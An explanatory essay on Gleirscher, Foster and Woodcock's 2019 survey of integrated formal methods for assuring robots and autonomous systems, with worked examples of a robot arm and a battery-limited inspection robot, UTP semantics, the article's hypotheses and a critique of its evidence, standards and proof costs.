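# Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock on integrated formal methods for robots and autonomous systems

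## What is the article, and what are integrated formal methods?

*New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (2019), by Mario Gleirscher, Simon Foster and Jim Woodcock, is a survey article and research agenda about how to show that robots and other autonomous machines are safe. The authors argue that engineers will need to combine several mathematical verification methods, because each captures only some aspects of a machine with software, electronics and moving parts. They concede that there is little good evidence for the benefit of such methods, and they call for research to measure that benefit as well as to build the tools.

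Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock posted a first version on the preprint server arXiv in December 2018. The journal ACM Computing Surveys then published the 36-page paper as article 117 of volume 52, issue 6. The University of York's repository lists the year as 2019, while dblp, a computer science bibliography, dates the issue to January 2020, so citations use either year.

Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock all worked at York at the time. Woodcock had been combining different modelling notations since at least 1990 and was lead author of a 2009 survey of formal methods in industry, published in the same journal. Gleirscher works on the safety of machines that share space with people. *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and Douthwaite, 2022) later presented tools for generating, verifying and testing the software that keeps a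 factory robot from hurting the people working with it.

Foster and Woodcock build a unifying framework of the kind the article recommends, which is relevant when weighing that recommendation. *Unifying Semantic Foundations for Automated Verification Tools in Isabelle/UTP* (2019) describes their framework, Isabelle/UTP. It puts Unifying Theories of Programming, a framework for giving different modelling languages a common logical meaning, inside a program that checks proofs. In *Certifiable RAS Assurance using Integrated Formal Methods*, a talk at a Huawei symposium in Paris, Woodcock (2019) said that the framework "scales up to industrial-strength languages". The article is more guarded and lists the lack of an agreed framework among the field's weaknesses. Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock acknowledge funding from the German research foundation DFG and from two projects of the British research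 council EPSRC, CyPhyAssure and RoboCalc. RoboCalc develops modelling and simulation tools for robot software.

### A robot arm at a workbench

Suppose a small robot arm hands parts to a person at a bench. The arm has three modes, Rest, Move and Halt, and a sensor detects whether a hand is within the arm's reach. The arm must not move while a hand is there. In *Verification of deciding requirements*, Gleirscher and Calinescu give guidance for such settings, where a robot and its operators share a repetitive task.

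That last sentence is an informal specification. Anyone can understand it, but it leaves open whether the arm may finish a movement it has already begun.

Engineers often draw a diagram instead, in a language such as UML (for software) or SysML (for whole systems). These languages are called semi-formal because they have fixed symbols and rules for combining them, but part of their meaning depends on prose and the reader's judgement. Suppose a diagram has an arrow from Rest to Move labelled "part ready" and an arrow from Move to Halt labelled "hand detected", and a part becomes ready while a hand is already in reach. If "hand detected" means the instant a hand arrives, that instant has passed, so the arm starts and keeps moving. If it means a condition that lasts as long as the hand is there, the arm starts and halts a moment later. Both readings break the safety rule, the first much more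 badly, and a hasty diagram does not show which one the engineer intended. According to Woodcock, roboticists at the time commonly used state diagrams that had no formal semantics, described only the controller and were not connected to the later simulations.

A formal semantics removes the doubt. It is a mapping from a notation's symbols to mathematical objects, and it fixes what a model means. For the arm, the object can be a set of permitted steps. In each cycle the controller reads the sensor and then chooses the next mode:

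| Mode now | Next mode if a hand is in reach | Next mode if the reach is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | Rest | Move if a part is waiting, otherwise Rest |
| Move | Halt | Rest if the arm has delivered the part, otherwise Move |
| Halt | Halt | Move |

A formal method is a way of describing a system in a language with exact mathematical meaning and analysing that description. Engineers can apply one from the first design onwards, which Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock call *ab initio* use, or to a program that already exists, which they call *post facto* use.

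Model checking is a kind of analysis in which a program explores the model's possible states and looks for one that breaks the rule. A state of the arm is a mode together with a sensor reading, which makes six combinations. Starting from Rest with the reach clear, the arm can get to four of them. "Move with a hand in reach" is not one of the four, so the rule holds in every run, however long. If the designer forgets the sensor in the first row and lets the arm move whenever a part is waiting, the checker finds the forbidden state after one cycle and prints the path that leads there. The weakness of model checking is that the number of states grows quickly. With ten yes-or-no sensors instead of one, each mode would have 1,024 combinations of readings, and each further sensor would double that number.

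Listing states fails altogether once a model contains quantities with infinitely many values. Let the sensor measure the distance *d* to the hand, and let the arm move at speed *v* only while

*d* > *vt* + *v*²/2*b*,

where *t* is the controller's reaction time and *b* the deceleration of the brake. The right-hand side is the distance that the arm covers before it stands still. At half a metre per second, with a reaction time of a tenth of a second and a deceleration of one metre per second squared, it comes to 17.5 centimetres. Nobody can try out every speed and distance. Theorem proving covers them all at once: someone derives from the equations of motion that the arm never strikes a hand that keeps still, and a proof assistant, a program made for the purpose, checks each logical step. The words "that keeps still" matter a great deal here. The arm needs 0.6 seconds to stop, and a hand that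 approaches at 1.6 metres per second covers another 96 centimetres in that time.

A detailed model refines a more abstract one if it allows only behaviour that the abstract one permits. For the arm, the abstract model might be a single rule that the next mode is never Move when a hand is in reach, with everything else allowed. Every step in the table obeys that rule, so the table refines it. Program code that refines the table also obeys the rule, so the rule doesn't have to be proved again for the code. An arm that never leaves Rest would also satisfy the rule, so a useful specification has to state what the machine must do as well as what it must avoid.

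### Where a proof sits in an assurance case

In Woodcock's account, regulators ask for an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe or otherwise dependable in a stated setting. No regulator will accept the arm on the basis of a theorem alone. The arm's assurance case would have a main claim such as "the arm is acceptably safe for trained operators at this bench", supported by narrower claims about the list of hazards, the controller, the sensor and the brake.

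The proof supports one of these narrower claims, the one about the controller, and each of its premises is a further claim that needs different evidence. Engineers have to measure the brake's deceleration and run trials to find out how often the sensor misses a gloved hand and how fast people reach. The proof doesn't show whether the hazard list is complete, since the list might omit a sharp edge on the part, for example.

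Within those limits, a proof has an advantage over much of the evidence in today's assurance cases. The safety researcher John Knight distinguished indirect evidence, such as records that a team followed a prescribed process, from direct evidence about the product itself, and he wanted more direct evidence. Gleirscher and colleagues adopt this distinction and believe that formal methods can deliver "critical fractions" of the direct evidence.

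They also hope to reduce the work that assurance cases require. The cases are laborious to write and complicated to maintain, and evaluators must check them rigorously. If a factory fits the arm with a faster motor, *v* changes, and someone has to find every claim that depended on the old value. Woodcock proposed tools that check the case automatically and produce a safety "diff", a list of what a change has affected. These tools could use the existing Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, a standard data format that links arguments to evidence from different system models.

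### What integration adds

The arm is now described by a table of modes and some equations of motion, and describing the sensor's errors would also require probabilities. Even if each analysis is correct, combining them can mislead. The arm passes from Move to Halt in a single step in the table, but this takes 0.6 seconds in the equations. An engineer who combines the two results might wrongly conclude that the arm is still as soon as the sensor reports a hand. "Halt" in the table therefore has to correspond to something definite in the equations, such as "the brake is on" or "the speed is zero".

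Gleirscher and colleagues use "integrated formal methods" to mean several formal methods used in coordination, with their meanings related to one another. The purpose is to reason consistently about properties that depend on software, electronic hardware and mechanical hardware at once. The idea is much older than the article. A conference series called Integrated Formal Methods began in 1999 with the narrower aim of combining notations for a system's behaviour with notations for its internal state. Its second meeting broadened the scope to include tools, refinement and the tracing of requirements through a project.

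### How the authors build their case

Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock organise their material as a SWOT analysis, a device from marketing that lists strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. The strengths and weaknesses are those of formal methods and the people who research them. Five strengths are paired with five weaknesses, and a pair can be two sides of one feature. Abstraction, for example, lets engineers concentrate on the properties that matter for safety, but it also opens a gap between the model and the machine.

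The opportunities are external. People who assure dependable systems already want to remove severe errors early, learn from accidents, turn assurance into a mature discipline and have adequate standards. The threats include disagreement about a common semantic base, a shortage of people who can carry out the proofs, and academic tools that nobody maintains. The authors propose a remedy for each of the five threats, but the remedies are vaguer than the threats, and three of them rely on better education.

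Eight working hypotheses follow from this analysis. The first two are that integrated methods can meet the challenge of assuring robots and that modern verification tools will automate evidence gathering. The boldest is that there is "no stable path to assured autonomy" without integrated formal methods. Two more are that integration requires a variety of methods for the different aspects of a robot and techniques for keeping the models consistent with each other. The last three concern persuading people outside the field. They are that practitioners should not change their procedures without compelling evidence, that researchers must demonstrate cost-effectiveness as well as technical effectiveness, and that current standards seem to lag behind the state of the art. Woodcock presented the first six, which exclude those on cost and standards, to the Paris audience as "our Position".

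The article closes with fifteen research questions and a catalogue of the results that the authors expect from answering them.

The article reviews literature, draws on some of the authors' earlier studies, and compares software with other branches of engineering to arrive at a position and an agenda. It contains no experiment. The review makes several of the hypotheses plausible, but not the one about a stable path, because showing that present assurance practice has failed in places does not rule out that an approach without integrated formal methods would succeed.

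### The Verified Software Initiative

Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock say they carried out their analysis along the lines of an earlier manifesto, *The Verified Software Initiative* (Hoare, Misra and colleagues, 2007), which has its own section on strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. Its first author, Tony Hoare, had laid much of the groundwork for proofs about programs in the 1960s. The manifesto proposed a fifteen-year international programme with three goals: a comprehensive theory of programming, a coherent set of tools that automates the theory, and a collection of realistic verified programs that could replace unverified ones in service. Here, a verified program is one with a machine-checked proof that it has certain clearly specified properties and is free of certain kinds of error. ACM Computing Surveys published the manifesto in 2009, in the same issue as Woodcock's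 survey of industrial practice.

Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock share some of Hoare and colleagues' worries, such as the shortage of trained people and academic rewards that favour quick papers over lasting tools, but they go further in other respects. Hoare and colleagues thought the main scientific risk was that applications vary too much for any single tool to meet all the demands. Integrated formal methods accommodate that variety by letting each tool do what it does well, as long as a common semantics connects the results.

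The two groups also differ on what should justify the research. Hoare and colleagues listed judging tool projects by their impact on industrial users as one of the threats, because it can stifle ideas that need more time. Gleirscher and his co-authors make further work conditional on demonstrating cost-effectiveness.

The largest change is in what is studied. According to the manifesto, other engineers have to cope with worn components and unpredictable surroundings, whereas software does not age and resembles a mathematical theorem in that respect. A robot's software does not age either, but the robot's brakes wear, its sensors get dirty, and the people around it do unexpected things. An argument for the robot's safety has to cover all of this as well as the program.

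## Why would an autonomous robot need several formal methods at once?

A robot that moves around and chooses its own tasks can go wrong in more ways than a factory arm that does one job at one bench. For example, a wheeled robot that inspects pumps in a chemical plant has software that decides which pump to visit next and brakes that have to respond within a fixed time. Its motion follows differential equations, its camera sometimes misreads a gauge, and people walk in front of it.

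Each formal method covers only part of this. CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes) describes the order in which events happen. The model checker Uppaal handles clocks and deadlines, the model checker PRISM calculates probabilities, and the theorem prover KeYmaera proves properties of continuous motion. But the claim that the robot will not run into anyone depends on all of these aspects, so someone has to combine results from several methods, and their models have to be consistent with one another.

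Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock rely here on Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018), who argue in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* that in robotics "only integrated formal methods will suffice". Farrell and colleagues cite work on driverless cars that join and leave a platoon, a line of vehicles driving close together. A team that included Fisher checked the cars' decisions with AJPF, a model checker for decision-making programs, and their timing with Uppaal. Another team used the refinement language Event-B to design a satellite system that reconfigures itself, and PRISM to assess its reliability. Each combination was specific to one system, and Farrell and colleagues found no general framework.

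In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2019), Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues from the same Liverpool group surveyed ten years of research. They counted 32 studies that used model checking, three that used theorem proving and eight that integrated several methods, with some studies in more than one category. Gleirscher and colleagues take three conclusions from the survey. Formalisation, the step of turning a robot and its surroundings into a formal model, remains the most critical and difficult task. The surveyed approaches do not provide enough evidence for certification and public trust. Integrated methods would be highly desirable if researchers could supply the missing translations between the main techniques.

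Size is one reason not to put everything about a robot into one large model. Luckcuck and colleagues mention a home-assistant robot for which the model checker needed about ten gigabytes of memory for each safety property. Another reason is that a language designed for one aspect of a robot is often awkward for the others.

### An illustration: battery and task sequence

In this made-up example, the inspection robot's battery holds 100 units of charge. Each inspection uses 30 units, including the drive to the pump, and the trip home uses 20. The safety rule is that the robot must never be out in the plant with too little charge to get home.

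A battery engineer might choose a state-based language such as Z or B, which describes a system by its variables and the operations that change them. The model has one variable, *charge*, and three operations. Inspect subtracts 30, Home subtracts 20 and Recharge sets the value to 100. The model tracks the charge correctly but doesn't fix the order of the operations, so it allows the sequence Inspect, Inspect, Recharge, Inspect, in which the robot recharges in the middle of the plant.

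A colleague who plans the robot's tasks might prefer CSP:

*Dock* = inspect → *Out*

*Out* = (inspect → *Out*) □ (home → recharge → *Dock*)

The arrow means "and then", and the box marks a choice. In this model the robot recharges only after it has gone home. But it may carry out three inspections in a row, which leaves it with 10 units of charge, too few to get home.

Either engineer could work around the problem. The Z model could have an extra variable for the robot's place in its round, and a CSP process can carry a number as a parameter. However, *Formally Verified Simulations of State-Rich Processes using Interaction Trees in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) points out that CSP has no explicit operators for changing state, such as assignment. These workarounds are a nuisance for one battery, but for a whole robot they would gradually turn each model into a clumsy copy of the other.

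A combined description is shorter. Starting with *charge* at 100:

*Dock* = inspect → *charge* := *charge* − 30 ; *Out*

*Out* = (*charge* ≥ 50 & inspect → *charge* := *charge* − 30 ; *Out*) □ (home → *charge* := *charge* − 20 ; recharge → *charge* := 100 ; *Dock*)

The safety rule is now easy to prove. The first inspection leaves 70 units. Any further inspection starts with at least 50 and so leaves at least 20, which is enough to get home. In practice the robot does two inspections, which leave it with 40 units, and then has to return.

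This is close to the notation of Circus, a language that combines the events of CSP, the state descriptions of Z and ordinary programming commands. *Unifying Model Execution and Deductive Verification with Interaction Trees in Isabelle/HOL* (Foster, Hur and Woodcock, 2024) uses the same pattern for a data buffer that offers an output only when it contains data.

### How Unifying Theories of Programming joins them

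The combined notation also needs a combined meaning. Circus gets one from Unifying Theories of Programming (UTP), which Tony Hoare and Jifeng He developed in the 1990s, building on Eric Hehner's idea of treating programs as predicates. A predicate is a statement that is true or false of particular values. In UTP it relates the values before a program runs, written *x*, to the values afterwards, written *x*'. The assignment *x* := *x* + 1 becomes

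*x*' = *x* + 1.

If there is a second variable *y*, the predicate must also include *y*' = *y*, because otherwise *y* could end up with any value. In the battery example, the effect of an inspection is *charge*' = *charge* − 30.

Running program *P* and then program *Q*, written *P* ; *Q*, means that *P* can get from the start state to some intermediate state, and *Q* can get from there to the end state. For two inspections, there is an intermediate charge *c* such that *c* = *charge* − 30 and *charge*' = *c* − 30. Eliminating *c* gives *charge*' = *charge* − 60.

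Refinement becomes logical implication, so *Q* refines *P* if *Q* implies *P* for all values of the variables before and after execution. Suppose the specification *charge*' ≥ *charge* − 40 allows an inspection to use at most 40 units. The program *charge*' = *charge* − 30 refines this specification because it implies it, but a program that used 45 units would not.

Events fit into the same scheme with one more variable. Let *tr* be the list of events so far. An inspection that the robot may start only with 50 units or more is then, in slightly simplified form,

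*charge* ≥ 50 and *charge*' = *charge* − 30 and *tr*' = *tr* followed by "inspect".

The battery and the task sequence now appear in one formula, and ordinary logic applies to both. UTP uses what Hoare and He call healthiness conditions to rule out some predicates, such as one in which *tr*' is shorter than *tr*, since nobody can undo past events. A UTP theory consists of a choice of variables and a set of these conditions. Researchers have written theories for concurrency, real time and systems that mix discrete steps with continuous change. *Probabilistic unifying relations for modelling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty* (2023) extends the approach to probability.

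Galois connections link one theory to another. A Galois connection is a pair of functions, one from a detailed description to a coarser one and one back again. Suppose a planning tool uses only two labels, "low" for less than 50 units and "fine" for the rest. Let α turn a set of charge levels into the matching labels, and let γ turn a set of labels into all the levels they cover. For every set of levels *C* and set of labels *L*,

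α(*C*) ⊆ *L* exactly when *C* ⊆ γ(*L*).

A level of 40 becomes "low", and converting "low" back gives the whole range from 0 to 49. This loses the exact figure, but the range still contains it, so proving with the labels that no inspection starts at "low" also proves it for the exact levels. The labels are too coarse to prove that the robot can get home, however, because "low" covers both 40 units and 10.

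Gleirscher and colleagues write that UTP enables "a definitive solution" to integrating states and events in the Circus languages. That claim is reasonable for states and events, but they say a robot model also needs differential equations, probability and rigid-body mechanics. Foster and colleagues concede that UTP models are expressive but not usually executable, so engineers can't simply step through one to see what it does.

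### Shared semantics and the obstacles to it

Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock want a unified semantics with well-defined mappings to whatever notation suits each field, so the battery engineer can keep Z and the planner can keep CSP. They contrast this with UML, whose designers in the 1990s had a unified syntax as a main goal. A common set of boxes and arrows helps people exchange diagrams, but it does not define what an arrow means, as with the factory arm's diagram. In 2019 researchers were still looking for a version of UML small enough to be given a complete semantics.

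Mechanical engineering offers a better precedent. An engineer calculating the dimensions of a machine part interprets its computer-aided drawing in one way, and the program that drives the cutting machine interprets it in another. The two interpretations are compatible because both are based on geometry.

Robotics has no agreed semantic base for integrating formal methods, which the article lists as Threat 1. Unifying Theories of Programming (UTP) is one of several candidates. Another is CSP||B, which *Formal refinement of extended state machines* (2016) describes as keeping the B models separate and using a CSP process to constrain their operations. To address the threat, the article proposes aligning work on integration with artefact models, which record the documents and models that a project produces and how they depend on each other. This would help a team trace a new battery figure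 through a project, but it would not settle which semantics everyone should use.

Threat 2 is "discontinuous and disintegrated" education, transfer to industry and tool development. Most commercial tools link models only in a shallow way, through shared repositories or exchange formats. Some well-supported tools are so heavyweight that it is hard to agree on a lean semantics for their models, and some vendors have an interest in hiding what their models mean. Gleirscher and colleagues see established languages and working habits as an even greater barrier, because a whole market of tools and methods depends on them. They propose continuously improving teaching, training and tools, and would use "regulated interface standards" to improve the tools. Only the standards would put pressure on vendors that want to hide what their models mean, and Gleirscher and colleagues do not say who should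 impose them.

### Hypotheses H1 to H5

Of the article's eight working hypotheses, the first five concern integration. In more detail, they are:

- H1: Tools that use integrated formal methods to build arguments and produce evidence can meet the challenge of assuring robots. Dividing arguments and evidence into modules will make assurance cases easier to maintain.
- H2: Modern verification tools will automate the gathering of evidence and will highlight problems when an assurance case changes or an incident occurs.
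- H3: There is "no stable path to assured autonomy" without integrated formal methods, and acceptable safety is much more likely with them than without them.
- H4: Success depends on integrating methods for many different aspects, including human-computer interaction, the interplay of safety and security, the robot's surroundings, and the absence of a human who can take over. The authors add that this "is not currently possible".
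- H5: Engineers need sophisticated techniques to integrate models and keep them synchronised. This will make it easier to build consistent models and to state their assumptions openly.

If H3 and H4 both hold, then assured autonomy requires integrated methods, the necessary integration was not possible in 2019, and so nobody had a stable path to assured autonomy that year.

### Is integration necessary or only useful?

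The premises give good reason to think that combining methods is useful. Robots mix very different kinds of behaviour, and Luckcuck and colleagues conclude that no single formalism can adequately capture all aspects of a robot. A fully formal argument about the whole robot would therefore need several methods. But H3 is about assurance, and an assurance case can also use non-formal evidence. Farrell and colleagues suggest testing for a robot's vision component, statistical analysis for a learning component, and model checking for the component that makes decisions.

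Engineers can also use formal methods without a general framework. For example, they can check a runtime monitor instead of the robot itself. The monitor is a small program that tracks what the robot does and intervenes when it is about to do something forbidden. For the inspection robot, the monitor could block any inspection that would start with less than 50 units, however complicated the planning software is. Using a monitor doesn't prove in advance that the robot will complete its work, and the intervention must itself be safe, which is easier to ensure for a robot on wheels than for a drone.

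Another option is to extend a single method. Stefan Mitsch and colleagues used KeYmaera, whose logic covers discrete decisions and continuous motion, to prove that a ground robot does not collide with fixed or moving obstacles. A defender of H3 might reply that such a logic is itself a form of integration. That reading would make H3 easier to defend but much less interesting, because H3 would no longer imply that separate methods need to be linked.

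In the platoon example, the team used two model checkers on one problem without a general framework for robotics. The example therefore supports using several methods, but it does not show that they need a common semantics. A common semantics is useful because results combined by hand may not fit together, which is a serious risk on a large project with many models. This argument supports the second half of H3, the claim about likelihood, better than the first half, although evidence that formal methods are effective in practice was weak in 2019.

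### The reality gap

A more basic objection applies to any model, integrated or not. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that engineers who rely too much on simulation may solve problems that don't exist in the real world, and that their programs may fail on a physical robot because it is hard to simulate how things really move and interact. The philosopher James Fetzer went further and doubted that verifying a model of a program can give any knowledge of how dependable the running program is.

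Suppose that in cold weather each inspection uses 45 units of battery charge instead of 30. The robot starts with 100 units and has 55 after the first inspection. It is still allowed to begin a second, which leaves it with 10 when it needs 20 to get home. The proof contains no mistake, but the battery model and the task model both assume that an inspection uses 30 units. Integration can remove contradictions between models, but it can't detect an error they share.

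Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock quote the statistician George Box's remark that "all models are wrong but some are useful" and conclude that engineers should judge a model by how informative it is. They also draw on Lee and Sirjani's *What Good are Models?* (2018), which recommends several models, each with its own purpose, over a single model that grows ever more detailed. This supports the case for integration, because engineers who use many small models have to relate them to one another.

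But Lee and Sirjani also distinguish scientific models, which describe something that already exists, from engineering models, which specify something people intend to build. The article leaves out this distinction. Lee and Sirjani apply Box's remark only to scientific models. A specification is right by definition, so if the machine does not match it, the machine is wrong. "An inspection uses 30 units" is a scientific model, and if it is false, someone has to measure again and correct it. "The robot starts a further inspection only with 50 units or more" is an engineering model, and a robot that breaks this rule has to be repaired. The proof of the safety rule depends on both models, so formal verification can establish only that the design satisfies the rule if the measured figures are right. Lee and Sirjani say that the match between a scientific model and the world can only ever be approximately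 assured.

The computer scientist Cliff Jones answered Fetzer that researchers verify hardware, programming languages and compilers as well as individual programs. This narrows the gap between a program and the computer that runs it, but not the gap between a battery model and a real battery in the cold. Monitors can help with the second gap. Mitsch and colleagues generated them automatically from verified models, and such a monitor could detect that an inspection had used 45 units and send the robot home with 55 left. Fetzer's doubt is therefore too sweeping, because people can learn something about a robot from a model if they test its assumptions and keep checking them while the robot works.

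### Hoare's question

There is also a historical reason to be wary of H3. In the 1970s it seemed reasonable to predict that unreliable components would severely limit the size of software, and this prediction helped motivate research on proving programs correct. Hoare admitted in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996) that the prediction had turned out wrong. Telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of updates a year. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie had traced several thousand deaths to dependence on computers, but software errors explained only about ten of them, most from a couple of cases of wrongly calculated radiation doses.

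Hoare's explanation was that programmers had adopted the habits of other engineers. They managed and reviewed their designs, tested widely, removed errors from products already in use and built in extra protection. Proof played little direct role, though he thought research on it had supplied many of the concepts good programmers used. About twenty years later, the applied mathematician John D. Cook observed that the question remained, since systems had grown far larger and formal methods were still uncommon.

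MacKenzie wondered how long this could last as software grew more complex, and Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock see robots as the kind of system that might end it. They may be right, but complexity alone is a weak argument, because the prediction that failed was also based on it. A better argument would identify which of Hoare's practices stops working for robots, most likely the removal of errors during use. Hoare compared software errors to two kinds of mosquito, one that bites at once and is soon swatted, and one that hardly ever bites and that people can live with. A rare error in a telephone exchange may drop a call, but in a robot that works among people it can injure someone the first time it occurs. Even so, ordinary extra protection, such as a larger battery or a lower top speed, also works for robots and requires no proof.

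## What evidence did the authors have, and what research did they ask for?

Researchers could in principle measure whether formal methods prevent enough errors to justify their cost, but few had done so by 2019. According to Gleirscher and colleagues, strong evidence that the methods work in practice was "still scarce". Much of the evidence they found was anecdotal, came from research laboratories or was too old to reflect current tools. Two comparative studies, from 1997 and 2002, suggested that formal methods are good at detecting errors, but critics disputed the design of the later one.

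*Bridging the Gap* (Le Goues, Jaspan and colleagues, 2018) proposed a scale of evidence to show software developers how well supported a recommendation is, with lower numbers for stronger evidence. Gleirscher and colleagues place a large fraction of formal methods studies at level 6 or 7, which they consider too weak to support conclusions.

Formal methods also had successes, most clearly with medical devices. Masci and colleagues formalised the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) safety requirements for the user interface of an infusion pump and used a proof assistant to verify the interface. Bowen and Reeves modelled a pump's interface in Z and generated test cases from the model. Harrison and colleagues checked the source code of a new dialysis machine for newborn babies against formal safety requirements. Gleirscher and colleagues credit such work with helping manufacturers to win the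 FDA's acceptance.

Samsung used concolic testing on the software of a flash storage platform. A concolic testing tool runs a program on some input and records the condition at each branch. It then uses a solver to find an input that would send the program down a different branch, and repeats this to work through the possible paths. Suppose the inspection robot's program tests whether the battery holds at least 50 units. A run with 70 units takes one branch, and the solver might then supply 49 to test the other branch.

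These cases show that formal methods can be useful on real products, but not how much the methods improved them, because nobody developed a second pump or storage platform without formal methods for comparison. Samsung also applied its technique to a finished program, so it didn't need a model made in advance. The combined models that Gleirscher and colleagues want for robots would mostly be built before the program is written, and they concede that there is particularly little evidence for this *ab initio* use.

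### Accident reports

Accident reports might supply some of the missing evidence. If investigators regularly traced accidents to their root causes, researchers could ask how many of those causes a formal method would have caught.

Gleirscher and colleagues looked at 377 reports from open databases covering aviation, cars, railways, energy and other fields. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (Gleirscher and Nyokabi, 2018) traces the analysis to a 2016 master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, which also included seven interviews with safety practitioners. An eighth interview came from another thesis.

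Many of the reports' analyses did not go deep enough, and few recorded software faults or specification errors in a way that revealed anything about the technology or the development process. Reports on aerospace, rail and power plants went deeper than those on cars, which Gleirscher and colleagues attribute to different regulations. Open databases tended to be less informative than closed ones. Where the reports gave root causes, Gleirscher and Nyokabi found human errors and specification errors more often than programming errors.

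The car reports attributed relatively few incidents to technology, perhaps because car software seldom fails or because investigators seldom looked at it. One of the interviewed experts thought there were probably many more software-related incidents than the known ones. Gleirscher and colleagues share this intuition but admit they lack clear evidence for it. Poor reports therefore obscure both the harm that better methods might have prevented and the cases in which they would have made no difference.

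Their main example is the unintended acceleration of Toyota cars. Investigators first blamed floor mats and sticky accelerator pedals for a fatal crash. NASA experts then tested the control system and used automated static analysis, which examines a program without running it, but they reached no firm conclusion. A third group reviewed the code and found defects in the software and the safety architecture that were likely causes of the accident.

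Gleirscher and colleagues take this as an argument for more powerful root cause analysis, including analysis with integrated formal methods. The case does support better root cause analysis, since the explanation changed as investigators looked more closely at the software. It is weaker support for formal methods, because people found the defects by reading code, and static analysis, the closest technique to a formal method that was used, was inconclusive.

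Access to incident data remained a problem for AI systems in 2025. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), public AI incident databases contain only publicly reported or voluntarily submitted information, and outsiders cannot analyse records that developers keep private. The third draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers would commit signatories to give the authorities a root cause analysis of serious incidents. Gleirscher and colleagues wanted similar rules for robots, and standardised data recorders like an aircraft's black box.

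### What engineers thought

The authors had two surveys. In the one by Gleirscher and Nyokabi, 124 safety practitioners answered at least some of the questions. They said that safety decisions rest mainly on expert opinion and experience from similar projects. Only 58 gave a usable answer about formal methods, and most of them expected a positive effect.

Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, ran a larger survey devoted to formal methods, and the 2019 article draws on an early version. They collected 216 responses online between August 2017 and March 2019. 180 respondents had already applied formal methods in some field and 36 had not, but only 19 did not intend to do so in future. The intended increase in use was in industrial jobs, while researchers and lecturers expected to use formal methods about as much as before.

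Respondents rated scalability, meaning whether a method copes with large and varied systems, as the toughest obstacle. Skills and education came second, and keeping proofs up to date worried them least. Those who planned to use formal methods less rated poor tools as the toughest obstacle. Gleirscher and Marmsoler conclude that respondents see the methods as useful but hard to use. They inferred usefulness from respondents' intention to use the methods more, and difficulty from the obstacle ratings.

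The answers were less encouraging about the methods that robots need. Respondents had made least use of formal methods for dynamical systems, which include anything whose motion follows differential equations. More of them wanted to reduce their modelling of such systems than to increase it. Analysis with process calculi, the family of languages that includes CSP, was the only kind that respondents did not generally intend to use more. Among practitioners who had used process calculi, 72% called scalability a tough challenge.

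This survey provides a good deal of evidence about what people find difficult. Austin and Parkin reached nearly the same conclusions in 1993 with a different sample, although they did not mention scalability. The survey is poor evidence on whether the methods work, because it records opinions and intentions. The respondents were also volunteers, at most 2% of the people the invitation may have reached, and their strongest reason for using formal methods was private interest.

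### Standards

Regulators' opinions might matter more than engineers'. Standards for safety-critical systems group systems by risk and set stricter requirements for the riskier groups. Gleirscher and colleagues examined IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and DO-178C for aircraft software. They report that even at the highest risk levels, these standards only "highly recommend" formal methods. Aviation has a separate supplement, DO-333, for companies that choose to use formal methods. Gleirscher and Marmsoler confirmed in 2020 that the standards still did not require formal methods, and their respondents named regulators as only a minor motive for using them.

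Britain's Health and Safety Executive had attributed 44% of the causes of certain safety-critical incidents to specification errors. Yet Gleirscher and colleagues judge that the standards are below the state of the art on writing and checking specifications and on analysing hazards early in a project. The safety researcher Peter Ladkin told them of failed attempts to strengthen the role of formal methods in IEC 61508. He blamed big companies for capturing the committees and proposed independent peer review.

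The article sums up this complaint in H8, the last of its working hypotheses, which holds that standards are a means of serving the public interest but that current ones may fail to secure adequate certification. A standards committee might reasonably reply that level 6 evidence does not justify imposing an expensive method on a whole industry. The case for better guidance on specifications is stronger than the case for compulsory proof, because the case for guidance rests on what is known about the causes of accidents.

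### Thirty-six years of proof

Cost was the other reason for doubt. Capers Jones and Olivier Bonsignour, who study the economics of software, estimated how long it would take to prove Windows 7 correct. They put its size at 160,000 function points, a measure of how much a program does, and assumed one provable algorithm for every five:

160,000 ÷ 5 = 32,000 algorithms.

An engineer who completes four proofs a day needs 8,000 working days. At about 222 working days a year, that is 36 years.

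The figure is for one person, so a hundred engineers could finish in 80 working days if they could divide the work evenly. The assumptions are a bigger problem than the size of the figure. Jones and Bonsignour thought that only about 5% of software staff had the necessary training, and the calculation holds only if the algorithms and requirements stay the same during the proving. They also suspected that many proofs contain errors, though they had little data on this.

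Gleirscher and colleagues replied that the estimate treats proof as manual work, while researchers were automating more and more of it. They still listed the lack of qualified people as Threat 4 and hoped that proof assistants built into ordinary development tools would help.

AI has since weakened the assumption of manual work much further, because AI systems now write long proofs that a proof assistant checks, often with little human help. If such a system could complete 4,000 suitable proofs a day instead of four, the 32,000 would take eight days, and repeating them after a change in the program would no longer be a serious burden. Faulty proofs are also less of a worry, since the proof assistant checks every step the same way, whoever wrote it.

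Someone still has to decide what to prove. Suppose the specification of an infusion pump says that the pump never delivers more than the dose entered. A nurse who means to type 2.5 leaves out the decimal point and enters 25, and the pump delivers 25. The software meets its specification and the proof is valid, but the specification should have required a dose limit or a warning. A faster prover would not have revealed the omission. Cliff Jones complained in 2003 that researchers paid too little attention to whether specifications are valid. His complaint is more pressing when proofs are easier to produce, because the shortage shifts from people who can write proofs to people who can judge whether a formal statement captures what a machine's users need.

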